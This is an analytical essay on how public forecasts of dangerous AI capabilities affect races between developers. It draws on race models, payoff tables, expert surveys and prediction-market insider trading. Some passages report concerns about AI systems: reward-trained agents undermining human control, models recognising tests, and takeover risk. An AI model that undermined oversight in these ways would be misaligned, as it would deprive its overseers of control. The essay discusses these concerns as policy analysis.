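Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that making capabilities public helps early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, because it discourages weak laggards from taking risks. Near the end, or in a well-established field, they think keeping capabilities private is safer. Unfortunately, people pay most attention to forecasts of dangerous capabilities when the end seems near. They also find more risk when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each state then benefits less from its own precautions. This version probably describes AI better than the basic model, because several companies test powerful systems and any of them could have an accident.

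### Close rivals and distant ones

In these models, effort is fixed and teams choose only how to divide it between speed and safety. Economists who study research races model how hard firms try, and find that this also depends on who is ahead. In the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled races in which firms observe and respond to each other's progress. As Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), this work covers both leapfrogging and the discouragement of firms that fall behind. In the most extreme models of this type, where luck plays no part, a follower gives up as soon as the leader is slightly ahead, because the leader can match any effort it makes. In less extreme versions, the follower slows down.

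News that the finish is near therefore affects close and distant rivals differently. A close rival has good reason to spend more, because the prize is nearer and still within reach. Grossman and Shapiro's *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* finds that even a firm without rivals would spend more as its work advances, if the project pays nothing until it is complete. A distant rival learns that it has less time to catch up, and may give up for the same reason that a newcomer three years from success might never enter.

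Firms that fall behind are less likely to be discouraged if they are unsure how hard the project is. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that a rival's success halfway through puts the rival further ahead but also suggests that the project is easier than it looked.

For example, using invented figures, suppose a firm thinks the stages of a project are equally likely to take an average of two years each or ten, with the exact time down to luck. A rival then finishes the first stage within a year. The chance of this is about 39% if stages are short and 10% if they are long, so the firm should now put the probability of short stages at about 80%. Its expected time per stage falls from six years to about three and a half. The rival's success is a feasibility signal that gives the firm more reason to continue, but whether it outweighs the discouragement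 of being further behind depends on how wide the gap has become. Choi also offers the model as a possible explanation for why firms sometimes shelve innovations, presumably because using one would encourage competitors.

By contrast, in Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, firms that don't know how easy an innovation is become more pessimistic the longer they go without success, and they cut their research or even leave the race. A credible forecast that success is near could keep such firms investing. If it didn't reveal who is ahead, they would get the encouragement Choi describes without the discouragement of learning that they are behind.

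Laggards do not always give up when they know they are behind. In the model in Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), firms build on what they have already learned, and under some conditions the firm behind tries to catch up. The laggard's response can also depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds off deploying unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a wider performance gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Telling a bitter enemy that it is far behind may therefore be a mistake, although in Armstrong's model a wide gap always means less risk.

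There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a two-player race game. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

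People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, contrary to the main hypothesis, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move, and people tended to follow an unsafe choice with one of their own. The finding in the paper's title, that players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead, came from an unplanned analysis, and its statistical significance depended on whether the researchers accounted for players' first moves. The experiment didn't compare players who could see their position with players who couldn't, and setbacks hurt only the person who took the risk. It supports the idea that people respond more readily to a rival's conduct than to a change in the odds, but it doesn't show that publishing positions makes a race more dangerous.

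### What a date reveals about position

Strictly speaking, Armstrong's result doesn't apply to most public forecasts, because they give only a date and don't name a company. But a date could still matter in these models in two ways.

Teams can learn from a public forecast how hard the problem is, which can change how much risk they take. Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work, so they were in effect ignorant of their own capability, odd as that may seem. A convincing forecast that current methods will be enough within a year would remove some of that ignorance. In their basic example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when teams go from knowing nothing to knowing only their own capability. This argument was stronger in 2013 than it is now, because the leading companies have since learned a great deal about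 which methods work.

A forecast date can also change how decisive the race seems. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress, or feel sure of the technical details, probably also believe that a small lead will decide the race. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could add to the risk. If they are right, a confident forecast that dangerous capabilities will arrive in 2027 could lead companies to skimp on safety even if it didn't change anyone's view of who is ahead. But this is a conjecture about beliefs, and they acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure.

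Some publications reveal where companies stand in the race, including OpenAI's report on its research intern and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Rankings on standard tests show whose released models are ahead, and a prediction market on which company will reach a milestone first would in effect forecast their positions. *AI 2027* gave both dates and positions, with a Chinese company trailing an American one. These sources fit the race models much better than a date alone does, so the case for keeping them private is stronger.

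Rivals may still misjudge who is ahead and by how much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Rankings of released models also leave out whatever companies are using internally. In Armstrong's model with e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead but believes the gap is 0.05 will run a 95% risk of disaster when 70% would have been enough to win. Accurate information would make this race safer, so comparing it with complete ignorance can be misleading when the real alternative is rumour.

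### Learning how dangerous the technology is

The teams in Armstrong's model already know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities usually come with warnings, and a developer that believes the warning may want to slow down to protect itself. Several recent models allow for this by treating a disaster as a *shared hazard*, which would ruin every competitor no matter who caused it.

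In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets beyond what safety research can handle, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%, and that safety research keeps up with half of full speed. (These figures are invented too.) If the risk is constant once the firms have outrun safety research, the model has two cutoffs:

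- If the risk is below 10% a year, lasting restraint is impossible. Racing together instead of keeping pace with safety research adds half of 40 − 20, or 10 percentage points, to the growth of each firm's profits, which more than makes up for the danger.
- If the risk is above 20% a year, all-out racing is no longer stable. A firm racing alone adds at most half of 40, or 20 points, to its growth, so it would rather ease off for a while even if its rival doesn't.

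Between the cutoffs, both racing and restraint are stable, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

The firms in this model know the risk from the start, but comparing cases with different levels of risk suggests how a warning could affect them. If both firms learn that the risk is 25% a year rather than 5%, all-out racing stops being stable. If they learn that it is 18% rather than 12%, their behavior need not change, because they might or might not race all-out at either level. Even a frightening warning may not stop firms that are already far beyond what safety research can handle, because waiting for the research to catch up would take too long.

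A forecast that AI research is about to accelerate, without matching good news about safety research, can counteract warnings about danger. If safety research can keep up with only a quarter of full speed, firms give up more growth by waiting for it, and the cutoffs rise to 15% and 30%. A risk of 12% a year, which previously allowed restraint, now leads to a race. So a forecaster who wants developers to slow down should probably give them reasons to believe in the danger, not just an early date.

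Information about position is also more useful when the hazard is shared, because a firm that is holding back wants to know whether its rival is doing the same. If firms in the example above can hide their progress for six months, one that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the model, restraint at intermediate risks can last only if this delay is short enough. Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels only once, so they can't make their restraint depend on what a rival does. So they can't benefit from seeing that a rival has slowed down, even though knowing that it is close can hurt them.

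Fudenberg and Koh reach a more mixed conclusion in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent and only further development is dangerous. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. But when firms only partly trust each other to act rationally, faster news can also do harm, because it makes waiting for the rival to stop first less risky. A moderate increase in speed can then destroy an agreement to stop early, while a larger one restores it.

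Being ahead can also allow a developer that fears catastrophe to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and safety, and that may consider catastrophe worse than losing to the other side. A frontrunner that fears catastrophe and expects to win may stop racing. If both states fear the rival's advantage more than catastrophe, they race even though both recognise that racing will probably end in catastrophe.

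Companies may also keep racing after they understand the danger, because each bears only part of it. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms in a market above a critical size race towards human-level AI even though they expect to lose by reaching it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much this matters. In the model, three competing labs get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose one rule, binding on all of them, to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing labs go at that speed. The comparison therefore illustrates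 the incentives and isn't a prediction.

Most of the gap in Gan's main case comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and a warning about danger wouldn't end that contest. But if every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing forecast dates wouldn't have this effect, because the findings that give a lab its lead would still be private.

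## How shared forecasts can help rivals hold back

If rivals fear the same milestone, a public forecast of it can give each a reason to expect restraint from the others. It also gives them a date to prepare for and a milestone they can write into a promise to slow down.

### How a shared danger changes the game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. A developer that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. If both race, neither gets ahead and both use up resources racing, so each gets 2. (The numbers are invented.) A does better by racing whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

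Now suppose both developers come to believe that if either races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would take 10 points from each of them. Each developer's expected payoff then falls by 2 points unless both hold back.

| | Payoffs (A, B) with no danger | Payoffs (A, B) with a 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| B races, A holds back | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
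| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A now gets 3 by also holding back and only 2 by racing, so neither has a reason to break mutual restraint. But mutual racing is stable too, because a developer that stops alone drops from 0 to −1.

The game changes once both sides believe the risk is above 10%, even if one believes it is 15% and the other 40%. Forecasts also differed in a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. They still agreed that the world needs a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if the plan will need a treaty.

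A forecast can also make winning the race look more valuable. If racing alone is worth 6 instead of 4, rivals must believe the risk is above 30% before restraint becomes stable. A forecast that raises the perceived benefit of racing more than the perceived risk may therefore leave them in the prisoner's dilemma.

Convincing only one side is also not enough. If A believes in the 20% risk and B believes there is none, B will race whatever A does. A expects this and races too, because 0 is better than −1, so the warning makes A more worried but doesn't change what either side does.

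The result can change if two racers are more dangerous than one. Suppose a second racer raises the risk from 20% to 40%. Racing alongside B is now worth −2 to A, so A drops out, which is worth −1. The risk of disaster falls, but B, which doesn't believe in the danger, is left in the lead.

### Knowing that the other side knows

Even if both developers believe in the danger, each has reason to hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, racing is worth 2q to A, and holding back is worth 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1. Holding back is better only if q is more than one half. B's choice depends in the same way on what B expects from A.

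Two developers who have each received a secret warning may both race, since neither knows that the other was warned too. A published forecast removes some of this doubt by becoming common knowledge.

But publishing a forecast only makes it common knowledge that the forecast exists. A may still suspect that B dismissed it as propaganda, especially if a competitor published it. An independent forecaster with a good record should help more, and a public reply from B would help even more. Governments can make such replies when they hold talks, and *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI came up during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026.

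For now, many developers seem to expect little restraint from each other, which corresponds to a low value of q in the table. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its nonprofit foundation, blames an attitude of "if I don't do this, someone else will" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

### Promises that take effect at a threshold

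A company that refuses to slow down today may still commit to slowing down once its models reach a capability threshold. Such a conditional commitment typically takes the form "if a model can do X, we will not go further until safeguard Y is in place".

A company that doubts AI will soon reach a dangerous capability threshold can promise to slow down if it does, at a low expected cost. If slowing down would cost the company $10 billion, and its managers think there is a 5% chance of reaching the threshold in the next three years, they expect the promise to cost about $500 million. A more worried rival gets the protection it wants. Companies may also find it easier to agree before anyone knows who will reach the threshold first.

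People who make a promise like this need to estimate when a model will cross the threshold, even though the promise sets no date, because safeguards take time to build. Christiano said in November 2026 that fixing the companies' security would take at least months and possibly six to twelve, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if the industry didn't slow. On those figures, a company that starts a twelve-month security project today has about a one-in-three chance of finishing too late. If it waits to start until its tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, it has to stop for up to a year or break its promise, and with a rival close behind it will be tempted to break it.

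An estimate of the pace also helps a company decide how often to test. Christiano has described AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. A company that tests every six months could miss most of that change.

Good thresholds are much harder to write for some dangers than for others, and a forecast can't fix a threshold that no one knows how to measure. Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI risk researcher, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' commitments before the companies have made claims precise enough to check.

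### Time for defenders to prepare

Encryption is a clear case of defenders using an early warning. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody had such a machine, so defenders had time to look for replacements. The US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for candidates in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024.

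Replacing encryption everywhere takes years, and an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. According to a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, defenders are already late if the time their data must stay secret plus the time needed to replace the encryption is longer than the time until such a computer exists.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and expects that in 15 years a machine will be able to break the encryption it uses now. Because 10 + 8 is three more than 15, the hospital is starting the replacement three years too late. Records it sends between years 5 and 8 will still be sensitive when the machine arrives. The hospital can work out the first two numbers itself, but it needs someone else's forecast of when the machine will arrive.

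Attackers can read the same forecast, but few of them could build a quantum computer, and the states that could build one were already interested. Researchers can also publish an estimate while withholding the details of an attack, as some have done.

AI forecasts can help defenders in the same way. Software companies could look for flaws before attackers have AI that finds them, and AI companies could secure their models before the models are worth stealing. It is harder to prepare for AI escaping human control, because no finished solution exists. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. More time would allow more research, though that research might not succeed.

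Early forecasts look better than late ones in two ways, although readers may find them easier to ignore. A hospital that needs eight years to prepare could finish with ten years' warning, but a one-year forecast would be almost useless to it. A distant date should also attract fewer competitors, since investors discount money they won't see for a decade.

### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

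In 2023 Christiano argued for publishing information about AI capabilities even if it attracted investment. He then ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. He meant tests, test results and descriptions of what models did well or badly, particularly for *language model agents*, which are programs that let a language model carry out a task in many steps. Although he was writing about measurements, most of his premises also apply to forecasts.

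Christiano argued that underestimating AI is dangerous. A company that thinks its model is weak won't pay for strong security, and one that wrongly believes its model can't recognise a test will trust the test results too much. Governments mostly respond to capabilities they know about. He thought realistic improvements in understanding what AI can do could cut the risk by tens of percent.

He also made the now familiar argument that outsiders learn much more from published results than AI companies do, because the companies' researchers use the models every day. And he doubted that more excitement would speed up development much. Enthusiasts were already pushing so hard that shortages of computing power and trained scientists were holding them back, so each new enthusiast added less than the one before.

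Christiano's most unusual premise was that a speed-up now partly slows progress later, because developers use up the easy improvements early. He guessed that gaining a day in 2023 through better agents would slow developers by half a day later on. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth at least twice as much for safety as a day in 2023, because more people will be working on the problem and they will have more realistic systems to study. If it is worth exactly twice as much, the later half-day makes up for the day lost in 2023. If the later slowdown is only a fifth of a day, society loses the equivalent of 0.6 days in 2023. Christiano considered any slowdown from zero to nine-tenths of a day reasonable.

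Finally, he thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they worked in steps that people could read and because better agent software let developers reach a given ability with a weaker underlying model. Leaving this last point aside, he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harms.

Readers objected most to the premise about agents. One expected companies to train agents by trial and error on long, complicated tasks until the agents no longer worked in steps people could follow. Christiano replied that models still got most of their ability from copying human reasoning. The objection has held up fairly well. Christiano writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that developers train agents to maximize reward, and that recent incidents suggest this could lead agents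 to undermine human control. But the case for sharing doesn't depend on agents being safe, and the reader who raised the objection thought sharing was probably good overall.

The premise that progress will be slower later also looks weaker now. As another reader noted, it assumes that the next big jump in ability won't be the fatal one. If dangerous AI is a year away, little time remains for slower progress to make up for a speed-up.

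One reader also worried that companies would compete for the top score on tests of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. People would then learn what AI could do but not whose model did it, which, judging by the race models, is better kept private. The evaluators had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

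Another suggestion is to ask whether people would have tried something anyway. Testing what users will attempt next month adds little danger, but showing them something they would never have thought of might start a new line of work. Evaluators can't always tell which of these they are doing.

### What 30 specialists thought

Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, faced the same question later in 2023. She wanted to launch two calls for proposals on measuring what language models could do, and expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought the benefits outweighed the speedup but worried about the *unilateralist's curse*. If many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them will take it, even if most of the others think it is harmful.

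She surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk for several years. She mainly asked for their "all-things-considered view" on whether running this request for proposals would be positive or negative, ignoring opportunity cost. Of the 30 who answered, 25 chose "Positive" or "Lean positive", four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose "Negative".

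Their first reactions were less favourable. Only 16 of the 30 liked the idea immediately, and 11 felt torn. One respondent feared that the tests would create a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for responding once they revealed a danger.

Cotra picked the sample herself from people already worried about AI, so we can't infer from it how a competitor or an investor would react. She told respondents in advance what she believed. Their answers weren't anonymous, and some may have hoped for grants from her employer. She is also married to Christiano, and for that reason barred his evaluation team from applying. Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, a majority of the sample, 25 of 47, would still have been in favour.

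The survey makes it unlikely that most specialists in the field secretly thought measuring capabilities was a mistake. But they were judging a funding programme in 2023, when dangerous AI seemed further away, and nobody asked them about publishing forecast dates.

### Openness about danger, secrecy about methods

Christiano still wants evidence about risk to be public. In his September statement, he asked developers to share it openly, slow down as necessary and work towards common safety standards. He put the risk he was describing at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In November, he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems and to a finding by METR. Published evidence seems to have made Christiano more eager to slow down.

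He also wants better forecasts. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the top priority is to understand whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

He worries much more about methods. He thinks companies should immediately stop improving training algorithms that a thief could quickly steal. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary that had stolen its work might race ahead. He said this as a private citizen and admitted that few people agree, although several other researchers and industry leaders also called for slower development in 2026.

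### Making all the research public

The AI Futures Project proposes nearly the opposite, provided the United States and China first reach a deal. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) recommend Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Larsen and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the plan. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo listed buying time as the plan's first principle and research transparency as its second.

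Under the plan, companies would keep model weights and some training data inside guarded data centres, while anyone could see nearly all of the code, algorithms and experiments. The main effect on the race is that companies could no longer get ahead by keeping algorithms secret. For example, a company might be tempted to train models that reason in a form people can't read because it fears a rival will do so first. With this work public, it could check that no rival was doing so, and it would have to share any gain of its own immediately. Outside scientists could also check a company's argument that its system was safe.

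The drawback of full openness is that secret projects would learn the methods too. The project roughly guesses that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with about 14% if researchers had to live and work inside sealed sites. It accepts this leakage because it is more worried about bad regulation than about secret projects.

Controlling chips makes the leak tolerable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. Even if one secret project obtained all the untraced 1.5%, it would have less than a sixtieth as many chips as the licensed sites. Critics reply that somebody might publish an algorithm so efficient that a few chips would be enough. The plan tries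 to prevent this by slowing work on algorithms and getting most improvement from larger training runs.

Without a deal, there would be no such control, and any company with a large data centre could use the published methods at full speed. A company that published alone would also give up the lead it could have used to pause, and would get nothing back from rivals that stayed silent. In Gan's model, immediate publication slows the race only if every lab does it, so each would want the others to go first. That is why the AI Futures Project can consistently recommend open research under a treaty while warning that China might steal the recipe today.

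Publishing a forecast date doesn't require a treaty in the same way, because it reveals hardly any methods. It might help bring about a treaty, as President Kennedy's 1963 forecast of nuclear proliferation may have done.

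## What forecasting platforms and expert panels reveal

Most published predictions of when dangerous AI will arrive come from forecasting websites, prediction markets and expert panels. How much a rival can learn from a prediction depends on who made it, what they knew, and how the question was worded.

### How each one produces a number

When a Metaculus question asks for a date, each user spreads probability over the possible years, and the site combines the users' curves into one. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a version that gives more weight to users who have been right before. In an older copy of Metaculus' *Date of Artificial General Intelligence*, the median of 1,421 forecasters was November 2031, with a one-in-four chance of arrival before June 2027 and the same chance after April 2042.

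Few questions about dangerous capabilities attract many forecasters. In Metaculus' *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025), forecasters predict when the company will "first report that an AI system reached or surpassed CBRN risk level 4". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, an AI at level 4 can substantially help experts develop new threats, such as a germ that could cause a pandemic. The question resolves based on Anthropic's own report and stays open until 2036. In 2025, the combined estimate was October 16, 2027, based on only three people's forecasts.

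Prediction markets get their probabilities from trading. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 11 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 20% expects to make 9 cents on each one. Such traders keep buying, and the price rises until they no longer expect a profit. In March 2026 the price on Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* implied an 11% chance. Three judges will review the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026 and decide whether the research in each came mainly from "giving an AI agent a single high-level research goal" and leaving it to do the rest. The question's author has bet $1,000 on "no" but has promised to follow the judges' votes.

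The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys selected AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with *superforecasters*, who have unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such a system could also do AI research. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it arrives at all. Superforecasters gave the same chance and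 a median date of 2047.

### What a rival's own staff would learn

These numbers add little to a leading AI company's own test results. The Metaculus date for Anthropic's level 4, for example, comes from just three people, presumably all outsiders.

Even an insider's forecast may contain little inside information. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but says he based the estimate on public information, which any rival can read. Rivals might still wonder whether private knowledge made him more confident.

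Companies can also produce such estimates themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by May 2026 AI systems were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's combined forecast but were still well behind professional forecasters.

Some public forecasts also contradict each other. In June 2026, AI Digest listed an 80% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 78% chance before 2040, which can't both be right if AGI means the same thing in both. A two-point error is harmless, but it suggests that few traders were paying attention to those years.

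For a ministry with no AI specialists, though, a median from a few hundred experts may be the best estimate available.

### Why the dates are decades apart

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, about 20 years before the panel's dates for AGI. Metaculus forecasters chose a date between the two. In March 2026, about 1,800 of them put the first general AI system in August 2032, according to a copy of the forecast at Longterm Wiki. Alexander says such a system must be able to pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set, among other things.

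| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would rather rely on than the best human researchers | Probably during 2027 |
| Clark | AI that could build its successor with no human involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) |
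| Metaculus users | First general AI system | August 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Definitions explain much of the gap. The same experts expect AI to handle the eight-hour software tasks 20 years before AGI arrives. An automated researcher has to be good at one job inside one company, at whatever price the company will pay. The panel's AGI must be on sale, affordable, and good at law, accounting and everything else people do at a desk, and most of the panel must agree that it meets these conditions.

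The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. The panel's medians assume that AGI arrives this century, and without that assumption they would be later still. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and an even chance of its coming by 2050 if it does, make only a 40% chance by 2050. On the experts' figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

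The panel also answered half a year before the AI Futures Project's November revision, and forecasts were changing quickly. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's median for a coding-only milestone as mid-2028, which is later than the date the project now gives for automating research.

But some of the disagreement is real. If automated research quickly produces much more capable AI systems, as the AI Futures Project expects, AGI in the panel's sense shouldn't take another 20 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The large majority of the forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies.

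Many experts may also have no settled view. In a 2016 survey that Alexander describes, AI researchers gave a median of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2138 when the question was about automating every occupation, although the survey's author considered the two questions equivalent.

Disagreement among forecasters makes their forecasts less informative, but not useless. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of automated research by 2028 and another gives 4%. A reader who trusts them equally should settle on 27%, which is still high enough to justify heavy spending on something so valuable. Many readers will instead pick whichever forecast suits them. This probably hinders efforts at restraint more than it slows the race, because one convinced investor can fund a new competitor, while a treaty needs both sides to believe in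 the danger.

### A record of being too slow

AI capabilities have often arrived sooner than forecasters expected. In the summer of 2022, AI researchers estimated when AI would reach a list of milestones. ChatGPT came out three months later and met five of them, according to judges whom Alexander cites. The researchers' median estimates for those five had ranged from four to ten years.

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have had the same problem. In January 2025, the combined forecast on Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025* was a 27% chance that OpenAI would report a "High" risk level by the end of the year. That July, OpenAI began treating one of its products as High for biological and chemical risk, though only as a precaution. The question had just six forecasters, so the miss is weak evidence about Metaculus as a whole.

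A 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey on biological risk is better evidence. Biosecurity experts and superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by spring 2025.

AI nearly reached one of the 2026 panel's year-end forecasts before the survey had closed. The panel forecast METR's *time horizon*, here the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by about 84% of the increase the median expert expected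 by the end of the year.

Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. Few of the panel can have expected this within about a year, though the early date doesn't make their forecast wrong.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were 90% sure that AI would soon beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and seven years later it still hadn't. Metaculus users came fairly close on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. In March 2026 they expected a top score of 91.4% before 2027, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

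Forecasters predicted dates that were too late partly because progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. Models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as those that don't, so anyone who extended the older trend guessed too late. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on them, so other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

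These forecasts predicted that capabilities would arrive later than they did. A competitor that trusted them would have felt less hurry, as would a government deciding whether to require safeguards. The most widely shared forecasts in those years therefore probably slowed the race slightly, and people were surprised later, when companies released the models.

### When traders know the answer

People with inside knowledge gain almost nothing by revealing it on an expert panel, but they can make a lot of money from it in a real-money market. Someone who knows that a model will come out on Thursday can buy contracts at 30 cents that will soon pay $1. If they buy enough, the price rises, and everyone watching can see that somebody is confident. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known real-money platforms, courted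 people with inside information because their bets added "signal".

OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't disclose the trades. The report also cites the data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events in 60 Polymarket accounts. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

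Other cases involve new models. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach) reports that a month earlier, one account made more than $150,000 by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. US prosecutors later charged a Google engineer whom they accuse of running an account with almost the same name. According to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), the charges concern $1.2 million in profits from bets on Google's search rankings.

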